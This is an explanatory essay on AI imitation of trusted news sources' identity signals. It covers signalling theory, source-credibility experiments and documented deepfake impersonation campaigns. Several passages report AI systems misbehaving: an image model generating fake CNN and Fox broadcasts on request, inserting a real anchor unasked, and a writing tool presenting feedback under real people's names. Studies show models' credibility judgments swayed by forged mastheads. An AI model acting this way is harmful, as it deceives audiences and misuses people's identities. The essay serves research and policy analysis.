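# Should AI models refuse to imitate the identity signals of trusted sources?

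## What is the difference between a style and an identity signal?

A generative AI model can write a news report in the measured tone of a public broadcaster. It can also add the broadcaster's name and logo, put a real correspondent's byline on the report and read it aloud in that correspondent's voice. Any journalism student learns to write in a measured tone, but a name, logo or voice affects who the audience thinks is speaking. Whether models should refuse to copy such features is a practical question for the companies that train them, and for the outlets, agencies, banks and individuals whose names people trust.

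A source is the outlet, institution or person that a message comes from or is presented as coming from. An identity signal is a feature that an audience uses to infer the source, such as a name, logo, byline, web address, face, voice or verification badge. Style imitation means copying a source's tone, structure, vocabulary and visual genre without claiming to be that source. Impersonation means presenting a message so that its audience is likely to believe it comes from a source that did not make or approve it.

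An identity signal is a feature of a message, while impersonation is something a person does to an audience, and either can occur without the other. A bank may train its staff to spot fraud by showing them a forged news broadcast with a real logo, without anyone mistaking it for the news. A scammer who calls and says "this is your bank's fraud team" impersonates the bank without copying a logo or a voice.

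Invented names fit the definitions badly. Strictly speaking, the "Denver Guardian" website impersonated nobody, because no newspaper of that name had ever existed. Clemm's *Distrust in name only* points out that the name played on those of the Denver Post and The Guardian. The site's made-up story about a dead FBI agent drew half a million shares on Facebook. A rule that protected only the exact names of existing outlets would have allowed the site, even though it borrowed the familiarity of two real papers.

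### Four kinds of feature, and one report in five versions

A model can copy four kinds of feature from a source. Manner covers writing and design, such as sentence length, vocabulary, the order in which a report gives its facts, and the coloured strip along the bottom of a news broadcast. Marks are the labels an organisation puts on its work, such as its name, logo, bylines and web address. Personal traits are features of a human being, such as the face, voice and signature. Authenticators are features backed by a third party or a secret key. They include the verification badge that a platform attaches to an account, and the provenance credential, which is signed data attached to a file to record who issued it and how they made or edited it.

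These categories depend on what audiences recognise, so a feature can move from one to another. Viewers take a red strip as a sign of television news in general. But if only one channel uses a certain typeface, colour and jingle together, the combination identifies that channel about as well as its logo does. Similarly, readers who can recognise a magazine from the prose of a single paragraph are using its style as an identity signal.

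Suppose someone wants a report that a bank has halted withdrawals, and the report is false. A customer who sees it has little time to check it before deciding whether to join the queue for their money, so the decision depends largely on who appears to be speaking. The five versions below make the same claim and differ only in their signals.

| Version | What the audience sees or hears | Kind of feature added |
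|---|---|---|
| 1 | The report in generic news style | The manner of a genre |
| 2 | The report in the manner of one real broadcaster, without its name | The manner of a particular source |
| 3 | The report with the broadcaster's name on it | A mark |
| 4 | The report with the name, the logo, the channel's layout and a real correspondent's byline | More marks, including a person's name |
| 5 | A video in which the correspondent's cloned face and voice deliver the report | Personal traits |

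The claim is equally false in all five versions in the table, so a rule against helping people spread falsehoods would treat them alike. A rule about identity signals has to separate the versions it allows from those it doesn't. The obvious dividing line is between versions 2 and 3, where a name first appears. This line is imperfect because a viewer who knows the broadcaster well may think of it without seeing its name, and because version 1 could also start a run on the bank.

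No version includes an authenticator, such as publication from the broadcaster's verified account. The forger would have to break into the account to publish the report there, and skill at imitation would not help with that.

### Why a signal carries information at all

The economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta analysed such features in their 2001 chapter "Trust in Signs". Cook, in *Trust in Society*, which contains the chapter, summarises it as two problems. The primary problem is whether a person will do what one is relying on them to do. Nobody can observe trustworthiness directly, so people judge it by signs, which creates the secondary problem of whether to trust those signs. Bacharach and Gambetta define a mimic as someone who lacks a property and deliberately displays its sign to pass as having it.

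Reputation does not remove the secondary problem, because a broadcaster's long record of accuracy helps viewers only if they can tell that today's message comes from that broadcaster. In 1990 the sociologist James Coleman retold a story about a manager at the London merchant bank Hambros. A Norwegian ship owner, whom the manager had every reason to trust, telephoned to ask for £200,000 within half an hour so that a shipyard in Amsterdam would release his vessel. The manager arranged it by telex while the man was still on the line. A trainee who had watched asked how the manager could be sure the caller was the ship owner, since a voice is easy to imitate over the phone.

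Signalling theory, the branch of game theory on which Bacharach and Gambetta draw, gives the conditions under which a sign settles the matter. Let B be what a sender gains when the audience believes the signal and C what it costs to produce. A signal separates real sources from mimics perfectly when

B(source) > C(source) and B(mimic) < C(mimic).

An identity signal is reliable only if it is worth sending for the real source but not for a mimic. In an invented example, a forger has bet against the bank's shares and will make £10,000 if viewers believe the broadcast. If a convincing forgery needs a studio, an editor and a lookalike presenter at a total cost of £50,000, the forger would lose money by making it, so a broadcast in the proper form is good evidence that the broadcaster made it. If the cost drops to £50, the forgery becomes profitable, and the audience can no longer rely on the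 signal even though the broadcaster has changed nothing.

Most signals fall short of perfect separation, and Bayes' rule measures what they are still worth:

odds of "genuine" after seeing the signal = odds before × P(signal if genuine) ÷ P(signal if forged).

Suppose a viewer thinks a report is equally likely to be genuine or forged. If every genuine report comes with full studio video and only one forged report in twenty does, seeing the video moves the odds to twenty to one that the report is genuine. If every forged report comes with video too, seeing it leaves the odds even. A signal is informative only while it is harder for mimics to produce than for the real source, and it becomes less informative as that difference shrinks.

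*How online misinformation works* (2025) distinguishes signals that are hard to produce from signals that are risky to fake. A peacock's tail is hard to produce because it burns energy and attracts predators, so only a fit bird can carry one. Some animals instead have badges of status that signal dominance, and punishment by other animals deters cheats. Names and logos resemble these badges. Anyone with a typewriter could always put a broadcaster's name at the top of a page, but the prospect of a lawsuit, a prosecution or a ruined reputation deterred most people.

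### What generative models do to the cost

Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, models the change formally, using job applications as the main example. Applicants have high or low ability, which employers cannot see, and they signal it with written work. AI assistance saves effort for both groups but saves more for the weaker one, so the gap in effort between them narrows. Strong applicants may then have to produce much more to stand out, and the extra work can exceed the effort AI saved them. Alternatively, both groups may send the same application and get the same assessment, so employers can no longer use it to tell them apart. Employers can then turn to what Vaccari calls a hard signal, such as a supervised work trial, for which AI is a poor substitute. The paper cites Galdin and Silbert (2025) and Cui and colleagues (2025), who document written applications becoming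 less informative. Cui and colleagues also found that employers gave more weight to work histories.

The parallel with news is only partial. A broadcaster cannot prove its identity by broadcasting better, whereas an applicant can at least try to write a better letter. For a broadcaster, the nearest equivalent to the work trial is an authenticator. The four kinds of feature also differ a great deal in how much less effort they now take to produce.

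Writing style has become easy to imitate. A forger once needed someone who could write like a newsroom, and clumsy prose gave many forgeries away. That clue is disappearing, and readers seem slow to adjust. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) argues that generative AI makes writing easier to produce and less credible as a social signal, and that readers generally can't tell whether a model helped write a text, especially when the text mixes human and machine writing. Even so, people still formed overly positive impressions of others from their written messages. This evidence concerns impressions of individuals, so it applies to news outlets only by analogy, but it suggests that people can keep relying on a signal well after it has lost its value.

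Models have made it easy to show a mark in a convincing setting, with the logo in the right corner of the screen, a presenter behind the desk and a plausible caption underneath. Typing a name takes as much effort as it always did. Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025), in *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, tested how easily a model produces such images for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They gave Google's Nano Banana Pro short prompts based on 30 false claims then in circulation. The model made an image for all 30 on the first attempt, typically within seconds, and the results included fabricated Fox News and CNN broadcasts.

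Marks stay honest mainly because mimics fear being caught, so it matters a lot how hard the audience tries to catch them. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (Fearon, 2013) models the contest between a mimic and the "dupe" whom the mimic hopes to deceive. In the model, the amount of mimicry and the effort targets put into detecting it depend on each other. Moderately accurate detection can keep mimicry rare even when the stakes are very high, and how much targets care about catching mimics determines the rate. This is fairly encouraging for versions 3 and 4 of the bank report, since a suspicious reader can look for the story on the broadcaster's website. It helps less where checking is slow or unreliable, or where a frightened customer does not stop to check.

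The difficulty of imitation has fallen most for personal traits. Two decades ago, it was reasonable to class the face with DNA as something no mimic could reproduce. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) describes a "cost collapse" in which prompts, templates and ready-made services replace skills such as video editing, graphic design and voice acting. Attackers can also keep trying until a result looks right for their intended audience. Someone can now make version 5 of the bank report with a suitable model and some footage of the correspondent, where it once took a production team and a very good impressionist.

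Authenticators are the exception, as long as we mean real ones and not pictures of them. A model can paint a blue tick beside an account name in a fake screenshot, but that doesn't make the platform verify the account, and the model cannot sign a file with a broadcaster's secret key. Similarly, anyone can draw a browser window with the right web address in the bar, but only someone who controls the domain can serve a page from it. This protects only people who check. A customer who sees the bank report as a cropped screenshot in a group chat may find a drawn tick as convincing as a real one.

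### How a model comes to imitate a source

In the simplest case, someone asks the model to imitate an identity signal, for example by requesting the bank report with a broadcaster's name on it. The model can then apply whatever rule it follows to an explicit request.

A company can also build the imitation into a product. In 2025 the writing assistant Grammarly launched Expert Review, a tool that offered users feedback under the names of real writers and editors. The journalist Julia Angwin sued its owner, Superhuman, on 11 March 2026. Her *Class Action Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company misappropriated the names and identities of hundreds of people for profit. According to the suit, they neither knew of the use nor consented to it, Bloomberg's *Grammarly Sued Over Feature Touting Unwitting ‘Expert’ Feedback* (2026) reports. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI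 tool using academics’ identities* reports that on the day the suit was filed, Superhuman announced it was disabling the feature, citing critical feedback. In Platformer's *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will and I hate it*, a journalist whose name the tool had used compared its output with a real edit. The real edit had involved several rounds of discussion with the writer, while the journalist found that the tool's version hardly felt like a review. On that account, Expert Review did nearly the reverse of version 2 of the bank report, because it supplied the name without the manner. The user had not asked the tool to copy any particular person, so a rule aimed only at users' requests would have missed it.

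Lastly, a model can attribute something to a source without being asked. Chomnalez and Rubinson requested an MSNBC broadcast reporting a false story about Israel and two American commentators. They named no presenter, but the model showed the real anchor Nicolle Wallace. In the bank example, this is like asking for version 3 and getting much of version 4, with a real person's face as well. Chatbots do something similar in text when they attribute an invented quotation to a newspaper. Refusal doesn't suit these cases because the user's request may have been ordinary, so the remedy has to be a change in what the model adds to its answer.

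A model can comply with a request in full, refuse it entirely, or comply partially, which means doing the legitimate part and leaving out or changing the part that would mislead. If asked for version 4, for example, a model might write the report for an invented channel with an invented correspondent. That would probably satisfy a screenwriter, but it might not satisfy a teacher who wants to show pupils what a forgery of a channel they actually watch would look like. If the model turned the teacher away altogether, that would be over-refusal, which means rejecting a legitimate request.

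Partial compliance protects people more when the missing signal is harder to put back. A user who receives version 2 can turn it into version 3 in a few seconds by typing the broadcaster's name at the top. Turning a video with an invented presenter into version 5 requires another tool that will clone the real correspondent's face and voice.

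## Does a trusted name change what people believe?

Leaving a broadcaster's name off a false report about a bank protects people only if the name would have led more of them to believe the report. Since the mid-twentieth century, researchers have tested the effect of names by showing people the same message attributed to different sources. They call any information participants get about a message's origin a source cue. In these experiments, a trusted name usually raises belief, though often by less than people's stated trust in outlets would suggest. The size of the increase depends on what readers would have thought of the claim without the name.

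### One article under two names

Hovland and Weiss (1951) ran the classic experiment, described in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*. They gave Yale history students a booklet of four articles on disputed questions, such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. Each article ended with the name of an author or publication. Some students read the submarine article attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class considered trustworthy, while others read it attributed to the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which 1% trusted. The students had given their opinions five days earlier, in what looked like an unrelated survey.

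The main analysis covers 244 readings by the 61 students who attended all three sessions. Under a trusted name, a net 23.0% of readings moved the student's opinion towards the article's conclusion, after subtracting those that moved it the other way, compared with 6.6% under a distrusted name. The gap varied a lot by topic. Oppenheimer's name produced a net change of 36% and Pravda's produced none, but on the future of cinemas a gossip columnist produced a slightly larger net change than Fortune magazine. The name affected whether students accepted an article but not how much of it they took in, since they scored about the same on a factual quiz whichever name they had seen.

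Four weeks later the advantage had disappeared. The net change under trusted names had fallen by 10.7 points to about 12%, and under distrusted names it had risen by 7.4 points to 14%. Psychologists call such a delayed rise a sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss proposed that people gradually stop connecting a claim with its source, so distrust of the source no longer keeps them from believing the claim. More than half of the students could still name the source when asked, so forgetting the name can't fully explain the result. The statistical test compared the two changes, so it doesn't separately establish that belief in the distrusted articles rose.

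If the same fading happens outside the classroom, a name matters most for claims that people act on immediately, such as the bank report. Someone who acts on a false health claim months later may no longer be thinking of its source.

The experiment had no version without a name, so the gap between Oppenheimer and Pravda could be because Oppenheimer's name raised belief or because Pravda's lowered it. Hovland and Weiss attributed it mainly to students rejecting the distrusted sources. Forgers rarely have to choose between a respected name and a notorious one. If they didn't borrow a broadcaster's name, they would realistically use an unfamiliar name or none.

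### A real broadcaster against an invented one

Bauer and Clemm von Hohenberg (2020), in *Believing and sharing information by fake sources*, came closer to testing the choice a forger faces between using a trusted name and inventing one. They showed 1,980 Germans a report with figures on family reunification for refugees. Half saw it attributed to Tagesschau, the news service of German public broadcasting, and half to "Nachrichten 360" ("News 360"), an outlet the researchers had made up. The report was true, but few people had read it, so participants could not rely on what they already knew.

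People believed the Tagesschau version more, by just over 0.6 points on a 7-point scale, according to Clemm's account of the results. When the researchers asked people how much they trusted each outlet, the gap was 1.2 points on a 5-point scale. The gap in belief was about 10% of its scale's range, and the gap in stated trust was 30%. People who say they trust one outlet far more than another may still believe reports from both to a similar degree.

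The small gap may mean that names matter little, or that an invented name gets most of the benefit of a real one as long as it sounds like news, as "Denver Guardian" did. The study could not tell which, because nobody saw the report without a source. The trust ratings give some support to the second explanation. The gaps between real and made-up outlets were smaller among people who said they knew the outlet they were rating, even though nobody could have known the made-up ones.

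The researchers also gave participants several reports that either matched or contradicted their attitudes. Participants who read matching reports were more likely to believe a later report from the same outlet, but only if the outlet was invented. Perhaps readers have a settled opinion of a broadcaster they grew up with, but judge an unfamiliar outlet by whether it agrees with them. If so, an invented outlet has to earn belief by telling readers what they like to hear, while an impostor using the broadcaster's name has its reputation from the first message.

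In an earlier experiment, during the 2017 German election campaign, Clemm von Hohenberg (the same researcher under his full surname) found an even weaker effect. He wrote pairs of stories with opposite facts on four policy topics and presented them as Facebook posts from either Tagesschau or "Neueste Nachrichten" ("Newest News"), a website that published made-up stories. Of the German experiments, this one is the closest to real impersonation, because it put a broadcaster's name on stories he had written. The name changed belief on only one topic, domestic security, and by less than 1 point on a scale from 0 to 10. Prior attitudes had a larger effect. The participants most favourable to migration rated a story about refugees succeeding in traineeships about 3 points more accurate than one about refugees dropping out.

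Domestic security was also the only topic on which attitudes made no difference. Readers may rely on the source when they have no other reason to accept or reject a story, although one topic in four is weak evidence for that. Clemm von Hohenberg suggests two explanations for the weak effect on the other topics. People may notice the source but not know whether to trust it, or they may overlook it because Facebook makes posts from all outlets look alike.

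In a 1951 study, the source's name and the reader's prior opinion affected judgments of an article about equally. Among students who already agreed with the article, 72% thought its conclusion was justified when it carried a trusted name, and 51% when it carried a distrusted one. Among students who didn't already agree, the figures were 50% and 37%. But the students read in a lecture room, had been told to read carefully, and expected a quiz.

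Comparing a famous outlet with an unknown one also doesn't show why the famous name has an effect. Readers may be responding to their familiarity with the New York Times, their view of its politics or their opinion of its accuracy. To isolate reputation, Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess (2022), in *When Do Sources Persuade?*, invented an outlet called "24hr Nation" and told some of their 2,497 American participants that it had won an award for independent journalism. Others read that it had won a mock prize for bad journalism, and later that it severely violated basic standards. The bad notices lowered trust in the outlet by 0.55 points on a 5-point scale, and part of the effect lasted about six days. A better reputation made opinion pieces on gun control and trade somewhat more persuasive, mainly those taking the conservative side, but made no difference to a piece on a less partisan employment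 policy. Reputation alone seems to persuade less than the 1951 results suggest, at least for an outlet that people have only just heard of.

### When the name and the claim don't match

Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media*, found that showing publishers' names more prominently did not help people tell true headlines from false ones. It ought to have helped if names raise belief. The study showed 562 Americans 12 true and 12 false headlines in the format of Facebook posts. One group saw no publisher, another saw the publisher's web address in small grey type, and a third saw the address and a large banner with the publisher's logo. The difference in perceived accuracy between true and false headlines was about the same in all three groups. A repeat with 1,845 people, using only the two versions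 that showed a publisher, gave the same result.

Further surveys suggested that this was because people already doubted most headlines from outlets they distrusted, even when they had no information about the source. For most headlines, readers therefore learned little from the publisher's name. The correlation between a headline's plausibility and trust in its publisher was 0.73 across the original 24 headlines, and 0.53 and 0.43 in two surveys using 600 headlines from 60 outlets.

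The publisher's name did make a difference when it clashed with the headline. In a final experiment with 2,007 people, naming a distrusted publisher lowered belief in plausible headlines, and naming a trusted publisher raised belief in implausible ones. The less plausible the headline, the more a trusted name raised belief in it. Displaying publishers' names prominently can therefore be counterproductive. Of 120 plausible headlines from distrusted outlets, the researchers found 65 entirely true and 34 at least partly false, and could not settle the other 21. Drawing attention to the publisher would have lowered belief in more true headlines than false ones.

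These results offer only limited reassurance about forgery, because every headline in the experiments had really come from the publisher named beneath it. Implausible headlines from trusted outlets were rare in the researchers' collection, as one would expect if those outlets check their stories. A forger who puts a broadcaster's name on a far-fetched claim creates this rare combination, in which the name adds most to belief. *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword* (Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues, 2025) describes a US campaign for governor that ran Facebook advertisements showing a newspaper headline that campaign staff had misleadingly edited.

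The experiments are compatible if a name influences belief mainly when readers notice it, have an opinion of it and lack better grounds for judging the claim. The German election stories concerned heated topics, so readers judged them mostly by their existing attitudes. Most of the American headlines were plausible or implausible on their face. By contrast, few customers have political feelings about a report that their bank has halted withdrawals, and many would doubt such an alarming report from a stranger. A broadcaster's name should therefore increase belief in this report more than it did for the average story in these studies, although none of the studies tested a claim that people had to act on.

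### A trustworthy manner, and news written by a model

A forgery's writing and layout can also make it more believable. Moland, Custodi and colleagues (2025) ran a survey experiment in Norway, Italy and Poland for *News Credibility in the Age of Misinformation*. They found that people trusted false information less when the outlet carrying it was more like a tabloid. The tabloid label covers an outlet's reputation as well as its writing and layout, so the result is consistent with an effect of style but doesn't separate it from the effect of reputation.

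Readers quickly form impressions of a news site's credibility. In Huang, Zhu and Mustafaraj (2019), *How Dependable are “First Impressions”*, participants saw each news website for 6 to 20 seconds and still rated the real ones more credible overall than the fake ones. The researchers attribute this to cues in the design and content of the pages. Generative models can now produce both the design and the text for a forger.

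Song, Suau and Santos Silva (2025), in *Trust in Disinformation Narratives*, asked 801 people in Spain and 800 in the UK to read three fake news articles and rate them from 1 (not true) to 8 (true). Trust did not differ significantly between articles written by a human and those written by ChatGPT, but it did vary with the topic and the reader's politics. The experiment took place in June 2023, and models have since become much better at writing. Because all the articles were false, the experiment can't show how much people trust AI-written fakes compared with real news.

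Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, showed 1,000 people political headlines with different numbers of likes, comments and shares. These numbers had no detectable effect on perceived accuracy. Assessments attached to the headlines raised it, whether they came from ChatGPT or from GroundNews, a service that classifies media bias, and the GroundNews ones had slightly more effect. A fake assessment from a body that readers respect might therefore be more useful to a forger than fake likes, comments and shares.

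### Machines that read the masthead

Forgers now have to get their work past AI models as well as people. AI assistants choose and summarise news for their users, and a model may assess a screenshot for a fact-checker or a moderation team before anyone looks at it. A false name that changes the model's output can affect what many people see.

In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) tested this on vision-language models, which can take images as input. They made screenshots of six news articles on uncontroversial subjects and changed only the masthead, the title at the top of the page. Four of the eight outlets were generally trusted (the New York Times, Reuters, the Guardian and the BBC) and four were tabloids, including the Sun and the National Enquirer. Some screenshots showed the outlet's name in ordinary lettering and others showed its real logo. Control versions had an invented masthead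 or none at all.

For each screenshot, the researchers asked whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source and compared the scores the model gave to the two possible answers:

credibility = score("Yes") − score("No").

The scores are in log-odds, where zero means the two answers are equally likely and each additional point multiplies the odds of "Yes" by about 2.7. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model studied most closely, the New York Times scored +6.32 and the National Enquirer −4.59 on the same articles. That means the odds were about 550 to 1 for "Yes" with the New York Times name and about 100 to 1 against with the National Enquirer name. Logos without a readable name also produced different scores for different outlets, with a range of 7.08 points compared with 10.91 for names. The model's ranking broadly matched that of Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that rates outlets, with a correlation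 of 0.88, though eight outlets are too few for a precise estimate.

The researchers then wrote two versions of each article with the same facts. One cited named sources and public records, and the other relied on anonymous sources and sensational language. The average scores were as follows.

| | Well-sourced article | Poorly sourced article |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted outlet's name | +4.87 | +1.58 |
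| Distrusted outlet's name | −1.00 | −4.21 |

Good sourcing raised the score by a little over 3 points under either kind of name, but the outlet's name determined whether the model leaned towards "Yes" or "No". In a regression with both factors on a common scale, the effect of the outlet's name was 1.79 times that of the sourcing.

The size of this effect depends partly on the wording of the question. The model had to rate the source, not the story, and someone who reads a shaky story in the New York Times could reasonably still consider the paper credible. Under four other wordings, the spread between outlets shrank to between 3.3 and 4.6 points. This objection doesn't undermine the finding that the model detected the poor sourcing. When Liao and Cao asked whether the article cited specific sources or records, the model's answers depended on the text, not the outlet's name.

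The researchers repeated the comparison on seven models. The outlet's name or logo outweighed the sourcing in five of them, and a web address in a drawn browser bar (nytimes.com or infowars.com) did so in four. A byline had much less effect, but that test compared the famous reporter Bob Woodward with "a contributor", a milder contrast than the one between the New York Times and InfoWars. The result therefore doesn't show that a model would ignore the correspondent's name in version 4 of the bank report. The larger models separated outlets more sharply, but all seven were fairly small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the experiment did not test any as large as the leading commercial systems.

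Models that read only text have similar preferences. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) asked twelve language models to choose between three news articles on each of 3,855 events, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. When the researchers falsely attributed the articles by swapping the outlets' names, without changing the text, the models' choices shifted noticeably. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and they chose a right-leaning article more often when it carried one of those outlets' names.

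A forger may not need a real name. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 models with invented facts and invented sources. Each model saw two tables that disagreed on a detail about a fictional person, building or event, first without sources and then with a source for each table. The study measured how much adding the sources changed the probability of each answer. Models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with a higher stated circulation. Repeating a claim from a weak source could reverse the preference, so a forger could repeat a claim instead of using a respectable name.

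It is unclear how easily developers can correct this. Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any news source, which did little and sometimes strengthened the preference. Liao and Cao told theirs to ignore the outlet and weigh only the evidence in the article, which shrank the gap between trusted and distrusted names by 89%. The different models and tasks may explain these results, but so may the instructions, since only Liao and Cao's gave the model something else to judge by. A shopping task in Khan and colleagues' study supports the second explanation, as telling a model to prioritise price raised its choice of the cheapest seller from 48% to 70%.

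### An experiment to separate manner from marks

A rule that lets models copy a broadcaster's style but not its name assumes that people are deceived mainly by the name. Testing this requires an experiment that varies the name and the style separately, with each participant seeing one of four versions of the same false report.

| | No broadcaster's name | Broadcaster's name |
|---|---|---|
| Generic news style | A | B |
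| The broadcaster's own manner | C | D |

If the letters stand for average belief in each group, then

effect of the name = ½[(B − A) + (D − C)]

effect of the manner = ½[(C − A) + (D − B)]

interaction = (D − C) − (B − A).

The interaction is the extra effect a name has when the report also sounds and looks like the broadcaster's work. Groups A, C and D correspond to the first three versions of the bank report. Group B, in which the name appears on a report that doesn't resemble the broadcaster's work, is needed to tell the two effects apart.

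A high score in C would mean that the manner deceives people by itself, so a rule about names would miss much of the harm. If B scored nearly as high as D, the name would account for most of the effect, but a user could type it in without help. A large positive interaction would be the biggest problem for a rule that permits style and forbids names, because the name's effect would depend on a convincing manner. The model would then be supplying the part that is harder to forge, and the user could easily add the name.

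Liao and Cao ran the closest version of this experiment, with machines as readers. Without a masthead, a page laid out like a serious newspaper scored +0.41 and one laid out like a tabloid scored −0.58, a gap of about 1 point. The gap between trusted and distrusted names was 5.79 points. This suggests that the name affected the model's scores much more than the layout did. However, trusted names appeared only on the serious layout and tabloid names only on the tabloid layout, so the study has no equivalent of group B. The articles were also all written in one register, so the study did not test imitation of a particular outlet's prose.

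None of the human experiments above crosses the two factors. Dias and colleagues added and removed publishers' names without changing the style of the headlines, and Moland and colleagues varied how tabloid-like an outlet was. A human version would need both plausible and implausible claims, because plausibility mattered so much in the study by Dias and colleagues. Researchers should also ask participants afterwards who published the report, to distinguish people who ignored the name from people who never saw it. If many in group C named the broadcaster, its manner would itself be an identity signal.

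Adding true reports would be useful, because a name that raises belief in true and false reports alike doesn't help readers tell them apart. Vaccari and colleagues included both in a study of 2,580 WhatsApp users in the UK, who saw true or false news attributed either to BBC News or to no source. The full experiment would need a larger sample. With four equal groups, the difference between the name's effect on true reports and its effect on false ones has twice the standard error of the name's average effect, so measuring that difference with the same precision takes four times as many people.

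## Are models being used to fake trusted sources, and would refusal stop it?

Forgers use generative models to fake news outlets, most often to imitate a voice. But some fakes that reach large audiences need little help from a model, because a copied logo is enough. A model's refusal prevents a forgery only if the forger would have used that model and can't easily get the same result another way. How easy that is depends on the signal, since anyone can paste in a logo but few people can imitate a correspondent's voice without software.

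### Copied logos and invented outlets

In 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found 101 TikTok accounts posing as Telemundo, Televisa, CNN and other outlets. They had 5.5 million followers in total and spread clickbait falsehoods until Indicator reported them to TikTok. Most used only the outlet's logo and a generic handle such as "breaking_us", while about a quarter included some version of the outlet's name in the handle. These are marks, as in version 3 of the bank report, and people can copy them without AI. According to Indicator, an account only has to make someone pause for three seconds to earn a view that may be worth money, and a familiar logo helps. The follower count doesn't show how many people thought they were following the real outlet.

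A few months earlier, Indicator had found 88 TikTok accounts that used AI avatars of real journalists to spread false stories about kidnapped children. Those accounts copied faces, so their owners did need a model. If every model had refused to make the avatars, the owners could have used logos instead, like the owners of the other 101 accounts.

DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* describes a network of 26 YouTube channels that used models far more extensively. DFRLab, a research group that studies online influence operations, found signs of AI in the channels' scripts, narration and thumbnails. Five channels had synthetic presenters sitting behind news desks. The channels' names often included words such as "news", "report" or "fact". One of them, Expert News, falsely claimed in January 2026 that a Russian attack had completely destroyed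 the port in Mykolaiv. The network mixed invented stories like this with summaries of real events, in the same tone and with the same production quality.

The channels had almost 2 million subscribers and more than 1.8 billion lifetime views. One channel accounted for over a billion views, and some channels were years old when the network apparently repurposed them in 2025, so the total may include views of older, unrelated videos. The audience was still large, and the channels built it without posing as any particular outlet, as in version 1 of the bank report. A model that refused to copy identity signals could still have produced nearly everything on these channels.

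The same may be true of many automated websites. Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, who track AI-generated news for NewsGuard, had identified 3,006 AI content sites by March 2026, but that count doesn't measure how many of the sites pretend to be someone else.

### Real footage with a new voice

Forgers often imitate a broadcaster by altering its own reports. In *Euronews journalists' voices stolen in fake anti-Ukraine videos*, Paternoster and Thomas (2026) examined clips from a pro-Russian Telegram channel with 34,861 subscribers. One clip added about 15 seconds to a genuine Euronews report about a fatal bar fire in Switzerland, using Euronews-style captions and an AI voice based on the reporter's. The added passage blamed a Ukrainian refugee, though there was no evidence for this. Another clip kept the graphics of a report on pensions but replaced the narration, so that the reporter seemed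 to blame low pensions on spending for refugees.

Euronews itself had therefore produced most of what made these clips look like its own. The forgers needed a model mainly for the voice, which mispronounced the name of the bar and differed from the reporter's in accent and rhythm. A regular viewer might have noticed, but someone who had never heard the reporter speak had no reason to.

The Russian campaign called Matryoshka, or Storm-1679, works in a similar way. Researchers named it after nesting dolls because its automated accounts hide behind one another. *Fake Euronews video claims Zelenskyy's parents under corruption investigation* (Thomas, 2026) describes a clip from July 2026 that used the branding of a Euronews morning show and an AI-generated voice. It also cited a nonexistent article in the newspaper Ukrainska Pravda. The clip drew millions of views. Ukraine's Center for Countering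 Disinformation, a government body, attributed it to Matryoshka.

In September 2026 the campaign turned to the US midterm elections. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) reports on 16 videos, all carrying CNN's logo, in which well-known actors appeared to urge people not to vote for Democrats. Lautman's *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that the makers used real footage of the actors, manipulated the audio and added the logo. A model's refusal to imitate the actors' voices might have affected these videos, but a refusal to draw CNN's logo would not have.

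Other midterm fakes used the names of local television stations. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) describes two that the fact-checking site Lead Stories investigated. A fake report attributed to WABI in Maine claimed that the politician Troy Jackson had threatened his staff with an axe. The station's general manager said WABI had not made or aired it, and a commercial detector rated the audio 99.1% likely to be AI-generated. The other clip used Cleveland 19's branding to present a fabricated accusation against Sherrod Brown, a Senate candidate in Ohio. The detector also classified its voiceover as AI-generated.

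*Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by MPR News, appears to cover the same clip about Brown. The clip showed photographs of Brown's former staff, including an intern who said the claims attributed to her were completely made up. Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, concluded that AI had probably generated or altered the video, but called it a "fairly low-tech fake". X removed the original posts and suspended the accounts, but copies remained online, some with hundreds of shares.

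Fraudsters use the same approach to make money. In *Deepfake warning*, Ramsey examined two videos for Which?, the British consumer organisation. The first promoted an app that led to online casinos, with the presenter of an imitation BBC News broadcast saying that a single mother had become a millionaire. The second, an advertisement on Facebook and Instagram, combined an imitation BBC report with a clip of Elon Musk apparently promoting an investment scheme that Which? had already identified as a scam. Which? did not identify the software they were made with or say how many people saw them. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removed the videos after Which? complained.

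Few of these cases go as far as the full version 5 of the bank report. The closest is a video from August 2026, described in Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja już wybrała prezydenta Francji* (2026). It was presented as coming from the French news site Blast and showed the journalists Edwy Plenel and Salomé Saqué, with convincing copies of their voices and mannerisms. At the other extreme, a forger may borrow only a journalist's name. Maldita.es' *‘I found out I’d been impersonated months later’* (2026) describes how Jorge Liboreiro, a Euronews reporter, learned from colleagues that his name had appeared on a false story about the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar.

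### How many fakes there are, and how far they travel

NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* is the largest count of such forgeries. According to Novaknown's *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands* (2026), NewsGuard found 906 fake reports that Russian influence operations published between March 2023 and September 2026 under the names of 163 outlets in 21 countries. Euronews was imitated most often, in 82 reports, followed by the French newspaper Libération, in 39. The BBC was imitated in 30.

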